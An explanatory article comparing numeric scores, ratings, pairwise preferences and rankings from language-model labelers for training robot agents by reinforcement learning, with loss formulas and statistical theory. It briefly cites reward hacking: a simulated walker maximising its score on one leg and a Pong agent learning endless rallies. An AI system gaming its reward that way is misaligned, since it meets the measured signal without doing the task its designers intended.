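# Pairwise preferences versus numeric scores from language-model labelers in reinforcement learning

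## What is asked of the language model, and how agents learn from its answers

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Traditionally, a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, or people judge samples of the agent's behavior and the reward is derived from their judgments. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used language models as judges, including vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The person or model that judges is called the labeler. A labeler can give one piece of behavior a numeric score, pick the better of two, or rank several, and published studies disagree about which kind of answer produces the best agent.

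### A robot arm and a drawer

Studies often use a task from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, in which the arm has to pull open a drawer. At each time step, the agent receives 39 numbers that describe the gripper's position and whether it is open, the positions and orientations of the objects, and the position of the goal. It then picks an action, which consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Three of them move the gripper in space, and the fourth sets the force in its fingers.

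The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In practice it is a neural network, and training the agent means adjusting that network. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at the drawer, which lasts at most 500 steps in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026). A segment is a stretch of a trajectory and can be as short as a single image. The agent receives a reward for each action and tries to maximize the sum of rewards, with later ones counting for less. A common setting multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Separately from the rewards, the simulator counts an attempt as a success if the drawer has moved out past a set distance.

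### Why the reward is the hard part

The simplest reward for opening the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This is easy to write, but an arm that starts out moving at random will seldom open a drawer, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A more helpful reward gives credit for progress, such as bringing the gripper near the handle and each centimeter the drawer moves. Someone then has to choose these terms, weight them and, on a physical robot, measure them. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, point to laboratories that have used accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to track liquid as it pours.

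Agents also exploit mistakes in the rewards that programmers write. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ordinary flaw in Meta-World's reward for sweeping a cube into a hole, which also gives the arm credit for grasping the cube, although the task does not require it. Programmers also have to write a new reward for each task, which is why *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) could survey 114 methods that try to replace this work with an evaluator that takes the task as an input.

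People can often recognize a good attempt without being able to write down what makes it good. But an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about less than 1% of the agent's experience and trained a second network to predict their judgments on the rest. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

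That is manageable, but harder tasks need more labels. For the drawer, Lee and colleagues set limits of 25,000 and 50,000 comparisons, labeled by a program that reads the simulator's true reward (ground-truth labels). At the contractors' pace, 50,000 comparisons would take one person roughly 42 to 69 hours. A language model is not necessarily quicker, but it doesn't use a person's time. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini took about 10 hours to make 10,000 comparisons, or 3.6 seconds each.

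### The training loop

Most of the robot studies that learn from comparisons use a version of the same loop. The agent acts, people compare short clips of its behavior, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the reward model's output. Christiano and colleagues, building on earlier work with simpler tasks, showed that this loop could train deep neural networks. PEBBLE reduced the amount of human feedback it needs, and RL-VLM-F replaced the people with a vision-language model.

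1. Collect behavior. The arm acts under its current policy, and the simulator stores every step, along with images of the scene. An untrained policy produces little worth judging, so PEBBLE begins with a warm-up in which the agent earns reward simply for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Katkuri and colleagues spend the first 18 of their 200 training rounds this way.
2. Sample segments. Wang and colleagues draw 40 random pairs of images every 4,000 steps, up to a ceiling of 20,000 pairs. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and favored pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.
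3. Ask the labeler. The language model receives the images and a short statement of the goal, "to open the drawer". Wang and colleagues ask in two stages, first for a description and comparison in free text, then for a bare label based on that text.
4. Fit the reward model. This is a much smaller network that takes an image and returns one number. Training adjusts it until its numbers agree with the labels as well as they can.
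5. Relabel stored experience. Every old step still carries a reward from an earlier, worse version of the reward model. PEBBLE recomputes them all.
6. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the new rewards.
7. Repeat. As the arm improves, the store fills with half-open and open drawers, and the next questions cover behavior that the earlier labels never touched.

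Relabeling lets the agent keep learning from old attempts. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because these cope better with a reward that keeps changing, but their agents needed more practice as a result. Collecting labels throughout training also matters. When the same team gathered all its labels at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

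In the drawer set-up, the policy receives the 39 numbers, while the labeler and the reward model receive only pictures. The method therefore suits tasks in which a picture, or a short series of them, shows how well the agent is doing. Researchers usually erase the robot from the pictures so that it does not block the view.

### The same drawer, asked about in three ways

Suppose the store holds three images: A, with the drawer shut; B, with it partly open; and C, with it fully open. The table shows how the three forms of question apply to them. Wang and colleagues worded the score and pair questions, and Katkuri and colleagues worded the ranking question. The answers are invented for illustration.

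| Form | Images in one question | Core of the prompt | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric score | B | "What score would you give the image in terms of achieving the goal?" (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.4 |
| Pairwise preference | A, then B | "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" (0 for the first, 1 for the second) | 1 |
| Ranking | A, B and C | "Rank the images from best to worst by how well they achieve the goal." | C, B, A |

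If B gets a score of 0.4 and C gets 1, the scores show both that C ranks higher and that the gap is large. But the model scores each image separately, so 0.4 has to mean the same thing in the first request and the ten-thousandth. A pairwise preference needs no fixed scale, though it gives only the order of two images and not the distance between them. A ranking also gives only order, but each answer covers more pairs. Ranking three images settles three pairs, and ranking five, the most that Katkuri and colleagues tried, settles ten.

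A rating falls between a score and a comparison. It is a score restricted to a few named classes. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the model rate an image of the drawer as bad, average or good. For household tasks such as putting a mug in a fridge, the paper also defines the classes, with "bad" meaning an uncompleted task and "average" covering partial completion.

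The prompts differ in other ways that could affect the labels. Wang and colleagues let the model answer −1 when it is unsure or sees no difference, and they discard those pairs. Katkuri and colleagues require a complete order even when the differences are subtle, so two nearly identical drawers still get a label, even if it is wrong. The prompts also vary in how much behavior they show. One still image cannot show whether a drawer is opening or closing. The PLARE method, from the Luu paper on learning without reward modeling, shows the model three frames per segment. *Robometer* (2026), which trains a general-purpose judge of robot behavior, uses a prompt that compares two trajectories by their progress on the task.

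### Using the answer as the reward, or fitting a reward model to it

The most direct way to get a reward from a language model's answer is to use the answer itself. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-3 for agents that play bargaining and negotiation games. According to the review *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), the prompt contains the task, the user's objective, a text description of the episode's outcome, and a question about whether that outcome meets the objective. The reply becomes the agent's reward. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a recent robotics example, a vision-language model writes its judgment in a fixed format, and a simple program converts the text into a number.

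Alternatively, as in step 4 of the loop, the language model labels a sample and a reward model supplies the reward everywhere else. This can take far fewer calls. A run in the study by Katkuri and colleagues lasts 100,000 steps, so a language model that scored every step would need 100,000 calls. Their standard ranking set-up, which uses a reward model, needs 728. Scoring only the end of each attempt would take 200 calls, but would give the agent only one number for every 500 actions.

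*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) compares three ways to learn from a language model's feedback when an agent's observations come with text captions. In the simplest, the language model labels captions as helpful or unhelpful, and the agent looks up the stored label whenever a caption recurs, so unlabeled captions get no useful answer. The second trains a classifier on the same labels, and the third fits a reward model to pairwise preferences. Both can score observations that the language model never labeled, but a fitted network introduces errors of its own. For that reason, PLARE trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

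Whether to ask the language model for scores or comparisons is a separate choice from whether to use its answers directly as rewards or fit a reward model to them. Wang and colleagues fit a reward model to scores as well as to pairs. *Large Reward Models* includes a version that makes comparisons, answering +1, −1 or 0, and uses the answer directly as the reward. If a study compares directly used scores with a reward model fitted to pairs, both choices differ, so its result cannot be attributed to the form of the question alone.

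### Faulty labels and a fixed budget

The labeler's mistakes affect what the agent learns, whichever method it uses to learn from the labels. Label noise is random or systematic disagreement between the labels and the true quality of the behavior. Position bias is a tendency to prefer an item because of its position in the prompt, such as favoring Image 1 regardless of which drawer it shows. Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer a longer item even when its quality is no higher, and it matters mainly for agents that produce text.

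The original case for comparisons came from human labelers, who, Christiano and colleagues found, could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Language models may not have the same difficulty, but Wang and colleagues expected them to, and chose pairs because raw scores can be noisy and inconsistent. In the ratings paper, Luu and colleagues argue against comparisons. They say that a single preference carries little information, that showing two trajectories roughly doubles what the model has to process, and that a model shown two equally bad attempts may invent a difference between them.

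*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that scores and pairwise judgments of the same robot videos regularly conflict. A video with a high completion score can lose when the labeler compares it directly with another. One form of question therefore can't simply replace the other, and the choice between them changes what the agent learns. Labeling also costs money, whether the budget is measured in labels, calls or images, so the evidence has to show which form yields the best policy for a given budget.

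## How scores, pairs and rankings are turned into a reward

To fit a reward model, researchers choose a loss, a formula whose value is larger the more the model's outputs disagree with the labels. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Whether labelers are asked for scores, pairwise preferences or rankings determines which loss researchers can use, but the rest of the training loop can stay the same.

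Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the three drawer images from the earlier example rewards of 0 (A, shut), 1 (B, half-open) and 2 (C, open). For segments longer than one image, the formulas below use the return, which is the sum of the rewards over all steps.

### Scores

The simplest way to learn from scores is regression, which trains the reward model to reproduce the labeler's numbers. With $r(x_i)$ for the model's output on image $i$, $s_i$ for the score and $N$ for the number of images, the usual loss is the mean squared error:

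$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i)-s_i\big)^2$$

If the labeler scores the drawers 0, 0.4 and 1, the squared errors are 0, 0.36 and 1, and the loss is their mean, about 0.45. The reward model ranks the drawers correctly, but regression still pulls its scores for B and C down to 0.4 and 1.

Wang and colleagues used regression for their score-based reward model. Christiano and colleagues tried regression on scores free of labeler error, taken from the simulator's own reward. On simulated robots, it still did much worse than learning from comparisons. They attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so much that the exact numbers were hard to predict. On Atari games, where they clipped the rewards, leaving little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

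Another problem with language models is that their scores are often coarse. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) used Llama3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to score how well a text followed a rule, from 0 to 1. The model's scores were mostly 0, 0.5 or 1.

The probabilities behind the answer contain more detail. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Before it prints "4", it has also given some probability to "3" and "5". Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of models that write summaries and dialogue, turned these probabilities into an expected score on a scale of 1 to 10:

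$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

Suppose the labeler gives one drawer image probabilities of 0.5 for "4", 0.3 for "5" and 0.2 for "6". The expected score is 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.7. If a second image gets 0.4 for "3", 0.5 for "4" and 0.1 for "5", its expected score is 3.7. The most likely score is "4" for both images, so they would tie if the labeler output only that score. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that using the most likely score discards the shape of the distribution, so different judgments can end up as the same number. The Google team rescaled the expected score to between −1 and 1 and used it directly as the reward, but it could also be used as a regression target.

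Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on four language models, using pairs of texts in which the better one was already known. Taking the mean of the distribution was more accurate than taking the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the most likely scores often tied. On a 9-point scale, they tied for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and the mean picked the better text in about 70% of those ties. On a 99-point scale, the tie rates were still 20% and 24%. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), adding probability-based scores to the printed ones raised the average rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.37.

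Asking the model to reason in writing before it scores can undo some of this gain. In the same tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, written reasoning concentrated the probabilities on one answer. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's mean scores fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's fell by less than a point. RL-VLM-F and many later robot studies ask for a written analysis first, so expected scores may help them less. Computing expected scores also requires access to the model's probabilities, so *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used only open models as judges when it computed them on a scale from 1 to 7.

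### Ratings

A rating such as "average" has no numeric value for a regression to match. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues solved this for human raters by converting the reward model's output into a probability for each possible rating. Luu and colleagues later adapted the method to vision-language models in ERL-VLM.

The first step is to normalize the returns. With $\hat R$ for the return that the reward model predicts for a segment, the normalized return is

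$$\tilde R=\frac{\hat R-\hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max}-\hat R_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the rated segments, in practice those in the current training batch. The worst segment gets 0 and the best gets 1, so the three drawers become 0, 0.5 and 1.

Next, the method sets boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many segments as the labeler put in it. Suppose a batch has normalized returns of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and the labeler rated three segments bad, two average and one good. The first boundary is halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.35, and the second is halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.85. These boundaries match only the number of segments in each class, so the loss is used to get the right segments into each one.

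The probability that a segment belongs to class $i$, which runs from boundary $\bar R_i$ to $\bar R_{i+1}$, is

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-\bar R_i)(\tilde R-\bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde R-\bar R_j)(\tilde R-\bar R_{j+1})}}$$

where $n$ is the number of classes and $k$ sets how sharply the formula separates them. Inside a class's range, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. Outside the range it is negative. The class that contains the return therefore always gets the highest probability. The table works this out for a normalized return of 0.8 and three equal classes.

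| Class | Range | Exponent with k = 1 | e to that power | Probability, k = 1 | Probability, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.33 | −(0.8)(0.467) = −0.373 | 0.688 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| Average | 0.33 to 0.67 | −(0.467)(0.133) = −0.062 | 0.940 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Good | 0.67 to 1 | −(0.133)(−0.2) = 0.027 | 1.027 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the labeler chose. With k = 1, it is 0.95 if the label is "good" and 1.35 if it is "bad".

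White and colleagues illustrate the formula with k = 30, while the ERL-VLM paper omits k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated walking and running tasks, with ratings computed from the simulator's reward. They found that k = 1 did best in four of six settings, and they recommend staying near it. This value spreads the probability very evenly across the classes, so with three equal classes, even the best segment in a batch gets only a 0.43 probability of being "good". The reward model can still learn the order, because raising the return of a "good" segment always lowers the loss a little.

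Rose and colleagues also proposed a formula based on the squared distance between the return and the middle of the class. Multiplying out the brackets in the original exponent gives the same squared distance plus a bonus for wide classes, so the two formulas agree exactly when all classes have the same width.

### When almost every rating is "bad"

An untrained arm rarely moves the drawer, so nearly all early images get a "bad" rating. White and colleagues list this imbalance as a limitation of their method, and Rose and colleagues say it explains why adding more classes sometimes made the agent perform worse.

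The harm comes from how the method sets its boundaries. If a batch contains only "bad" images, normalization still spreads their returns from 0 to 1, and the boundary rule assigns that whole range to "bad". Nothing in the batch trains the reward model to give an open drawer a higher reward. Luu and colleagues found that the model then tends to predict the most common class for everything.

They argue that comparisons suffer less from this imbalance because every pair has a winner and a loser, but that is true only of pairs with a visible difference. If 90% of the stored images show a shut drawer, 81% of random pairs contain two shut drawers. RL-VLM-F discards such pairs if the labeler correctly reports no difference. When good behavior is rare early in training, a rating method therefore gets unbalanced labels, and many of a pairwise method's calls to the labeler produce no usable label.

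ERL-VLM makes three changes. It samples each training batch so that every class appears in it, and it weights the loss by class frequency to offset the remaining imbalance. It also replaces cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, to limit the damage from wrong labels:

$$L=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big|\mu_i-Q(i)\big|$$

Here $\mu_i$ is 1 for the class that the labeler chose and 0 for the others. The sum simplifies to twice the probability that the model gives to all the other classes, so it cannot exceed 2. If the labeler wrongly calls the segment in the table "bad" and k = 30, cross-entropy is about 12, which is enough for one mistake to outweigh many correct labels, while the absolute error stays just under 2. But a correct label also has little effect when the model strongly disagrees with it.

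In tests on three Meta-World tasks, with three runs each, all of these changes helped, and the new loss helped most. Its benefit is a little puzzling because, with k = 1 and three equal classes, cross-entropy cannot rise above about 1.5, so there are no extreme losses to guard against. Either the code used a larger k than the printed formula, or the new loss helps for some other reason. Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which kept cross-entropy but spread a tenth of each label's weight evenly over the three classes. It did not help on the drawer task, perhaps because it assumes a fixed error rate, which is hard to estimate for a language model.

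### Pairs

For pairs, nearly all of these studies use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a labeler prefers one item:

$$P(C\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_C-r_B)}}$$

If C has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, C beats B with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. B beats A with the same probability, since the gap is also 1, and C beats A with probability 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

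The loss is again cross-entropy. With $\mu$ equal to 1 if the labeler prefers the first item and 0 if it prefers the second, the loss for one pair is

$$L=-\mu\log P(1\succ 2)-(1-\mu)\log P(2\succ 1)$$

The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeler prefers C to B, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if it prefers B. The update to the two rewards is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A surprising label therefore changes the rewards more than an expected one.

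Studies differ in what they do when the labeler sees no difference. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good and set $\mu$ to 0.5. The loss is then lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1, so training on the label moves the rewards closer together. They dropped pairs that people said they could not compare. Wang and colleagues discarded both ties and unsure answers. This is safer if the model is often just unsure, but it loses information when there is a real tie, such as two drawers that are equally far open.

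A label can also fall between a clear preference and a tie. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", asked again with the two texts in reverse order, and averaged the results. The loss is lowest at a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for a label of 0.6 to 0.4, and at a gap of 2.2 for a label of 0.9 to 0.1. Such soft labels can therefore convey how far apart two texts are in quality, if the model's confidence tracks that difference.

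The basic formula implies that a labeler almost never errs when the reward gap between two clips is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P+0.05$. With a reward gap of 10, this reduces the loss for a wrong label from about 10 to about 3.

### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to three or more items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For $K$ items in order from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

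$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

where $r_k$ is the reward of the item in place $k$. For the correct order C, B, A:

- C comes first out of three with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665.
- B comes first out of the remaining two with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731.
- A is the only one left, so its probability is 1.

The product is 0.49, compared with 0.17 if all six orders were equally likely. The loss is −log 0.49 = 0.72. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

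Rank-breaking instead splits the ranking into all the pairs it implies and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each. A ranking of $K$ items gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. OpenAI fitted the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way, according to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). Katkuri and colleagues tested both methods on robot tasks, using the same kind of ranking request for each and discarding invalid rankings.

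For the correct order, rank-breaking gives a loss of 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.13 = 0.75, close to the Plackett-Luce figure. The methods differ more when the labeler makes a mistake. If it puts the shut drawer first and gives the order A, C, B, two of the three implied pairs are wrong, and the loss is 3.75 with rank-breaking and 2.72 with Plackett-Luce. Rank-breaking treats the pairs as independent evidence, though they come from one answer and can share one mistake. It also assigns a 13% probability to circular results, such as C beating B, B beating A and A beating C, which no ranking can produce. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the Plackett-Luce model is correct, both methods approach the true reward as data accumulate. The full ranking likelihood eventually makes better use of the data.

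### What the labels leave open

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. If the drawers' rewards were 100, 101 and 102 instead of 0, 1 and 2, every probability above would be the same. Pairs and rankings therefore determine the rewards only up to an added constant. Zhu and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their theory by requiring the reward model's parameters to sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to average zero before training the agent.

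The size of the reward gap also reflects how reliably the labeler tells two drawers apart, which need not match how far the drawer has moved. If the labeler prefers C to B in 73% of repeated comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 1, and at 95% it is 2.9. If it always prefers C, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only limits on the network or its training stop the gap from growing. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the rewards to a constant spread.

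Scores do fix a level and a scale, but both depend on how the labeler uses the numbers. Tripathi and colleagues note that raters may interpret the same scale differently. One labeler might give the half-open drawer 0.4 and another 0.7, while both give the open drawer 1. Their pairwise preferences would be identical, but the agent would gain twice as much for opening the drawer the rest of the way under the first labeler's scores.

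Ratings also indicate absolute quality, since "bad" means the same thing whatever else is in the batch. White and colleagues count this as one of the advantages of ratings over preferences. But their normalization removes much of this information, because multiplying every return by ten or adding five to each leaves the normalized returns unchanged.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy unless all attempts last equally long, in which case every total changes by the same amount. Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the drawer is open. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, an arm that holds the drawer half-open for 100 steps collects 100, while one that opens it at once collects 2. After subtracting 2 from every reward, the first arm gets −100 and the second gets 0. Both sets of rewards fit the pairs and rankings equally well, but they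 favor opposite behavior. Scores of 0.4 and 1 have the same problem, since 100 steps at 0.4 add up to 40, while opening the drawer at once earns 1. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing early endings from all episodes, although their stated reason was that an ending can reveal what the task is.

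## What statistical theory predicts about scoring and comparing

Statisticians studied the choice between scoring and comparing, mostly for human raters, long before anyone trained agents on language models' answers. Their results are exact, but how reliable they are in practice depends on their assumptions about how the labeler errs.

### How much one answer can carry

An answer with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, and it carries that much only if all the values are equally likely. Since $K$ items have $K!$ possible orders, a ranking of them carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits.

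| Answer | Possible values | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rating with three classes | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Ranking of 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Ranking of 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranking of 5 | 120 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

A ranking of five images settles ten pairs but carries 6.9 bits rather than 10, because some of the pairs follow from others.

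Real answers carry less information than these maximums. If 90% of images are rated "bad" and the other two classes get 5% each, a rating carries 0.57 bits on average. A model that only gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 effectively uses three classes. Errors reduce the information even more. A preference that is wrong at random 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits. Scores have the highest maximum per image shown, but which form of answer does best also depends on how noisy each one is.

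### From noisy scores to ordering errors

Errors in scores and errors in preferences come in different units, but one converts easily into the other. Suppose the true qualities of two drawer images are 0.1 apart, and the labeler's score for each image includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two scores then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.1 = 0.141$. The scores order the images correctly whenever that difference is positive, which happens with probability

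$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.141}\right)=0.76$$

where $\delta$ is the quality gap, $s$ is the noise in one score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this pair, the scores are as good at ordering as direct comparisons that are right 76% of the time. The figure is 64% for a gap of 0.05 and 92% for a gap of 0.2. Averaging four independent scores of each image halves the noise, so it also raises the accuracy for the original pair to 92%.

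In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found in experiments that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. If they did, asking for scores could never be worse than asking for comparisons, since any two scores yield a comparison.

### When comparisons beat scores

The team gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The tasks included estimating the areas of circles, people's ages and the number of spelling mistakes in a text. Half the versions, assigned at random, asked for numbers and the other half asked for comparisons. To count errors, the team converted the numbers into comparisons. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports revised results, with fewer errors for direct comparisons on six of the seven tasks. The gap was wide for circles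 (6% for comparisons against 17% for numbers) and small for spelling (40% against 42%). The exception was rating advertising taglines (44% against 42%), but taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparisons were also faster on every task.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) later tested data from six such experiments. The evidence that direct comparisons differ from converted scores was stronger on the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines and search results.

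Lower error still has to make up for a less informative answer. To work out when it does, Shah and colleagues assume that every item has a true quality. A score equals that quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison reports the sign of the quality difference after adding independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. With $n$ answers spread evenly over $d$ items, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error per item is

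$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{pairs: } c\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $c$ depends on how widely the qualities are spread compared with the noise, but not on $n$ or $d$. Both errors therefore shrink at the same rate, and once there are enough answers for the result to apply, collecting more won't change which method wins. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items of known quality, measuring the noise, and choosing on that basis.

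Their proof gives only very loose bounds on $c$. If $\sigma_o$ is half the range of qualities, $c$ lies somewhere between 0.00002 and 10,000. A standard large-sample calculation is more useful. It gives a $c$ of about $\pi/4$, or 0.79, when there are many items whose qualities are close together compared with the noise. Pairs then do better if $\sigma_o$ is less than 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. Subtracting two separate scores gives noise of 1.41 times $\sigma_c$, so direct comparisons have to be at least 20% less noisy than subtracted scores to do better with the same number of answers. If the budget is set by the number of images instead, they have to be at least 44% less noisy, since each comparison uses two images. The requirement gets stricter when the items' qualities are far apart, because the answers become predictable.

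The follow-up also estimated the items' qualities from the answers of five workers at a time. Pairwise comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) and for the pitch of piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores did slightly better for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). The raw rates of ordering errors had been nearly equal for spelling and also close for distances (17% and 20%), so those rates alone don't predict which method gives the more accurate estimates.

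### Scores on different scales

Averaging scores reduces independent noise but does not remove differences in how labelers use the scale. The usual response is to keep only the order of the scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this throws away usable information even if reviewers distort the scale arbitrarily, as long as each reviewer always gives a better item a higher score.

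In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. No reviewer has seen both items, so rankings say nothing and the best ranking-based method is a coin toss. Always picking the item with the higher score is not guaranteed to beat the coin, and neither is any other fixed rule. What works is to pick the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores:

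$$P=\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2},\qquad \text{for example } w(x)=\frac{x}{1+x}$$

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the rule picks correctly with probability 0.72. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, and the probability falls to 0.36. The average is 0.54, which is above 0.5 because the score gap is always larger when the higher score belongs to the better item.

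The gain is small, and one reliable direct comparison would have settled the question. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful reviewers, noting that hurried workers may give scores that contradict their own rankings. Language models do the same, as *TrustRoboReward* reported for robot videos. The theorem therefore justifies keeping badly calibrated scores, but not preferring them to comparisons.

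### Whether longer rankings help

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features. With pairs, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. For rankings of $K$ items fitted with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, the bound grows with $K^2$, a factor of 25 for rankings of five. Their bound for rank-breaking does not have this factor. Zhu and colleagues say that their analysis of the full likelihood is probably loose, so the $K^2$ factor may not mean that longer rankings are harmful.

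When all the items are equally good, the large-sample efficiency can be calculated exactly. The table shows how many separately answered pairs would give as much information about the rewards as a single ranking.

| Items ranked | Pairs implied | Separate pairs it is worth | Extra rankings needed with rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 9% |

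If the labeler judges five images as reliably as two, a ranking of five thus gives as much information as 5.4 comparisons, while showing the labeler only 2.5 times as many images as one comparison. Using the full likelihood reduces the number of rankings needed by less than a tenth, so it is unsurprising that Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods after correcting for multiple tests.

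Work on choosing the best item from a set supports the same conclusion. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that learning from a ranking of the top $m$ items can be $m$ times as efficient as learning from the winner alone. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) obtains a similar gain by splitting rankings into pairs (rank-breaking), which shows that the pairs keep most of a ranking's value.

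Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, tried to fix the earlier guarantees, which did not improve with longer rankings and sometimes got worse. According to Katkuri and colleagues, they prove that efficiency increases with ranking length if the learner selects informative items to rank. In their experiments, however, rank-breaking was faster to compute and performed better than the full likelihood. These findings are compatible because the full likelihood's advantage is small, and the proof of it requires plenty of data and a labeler who follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

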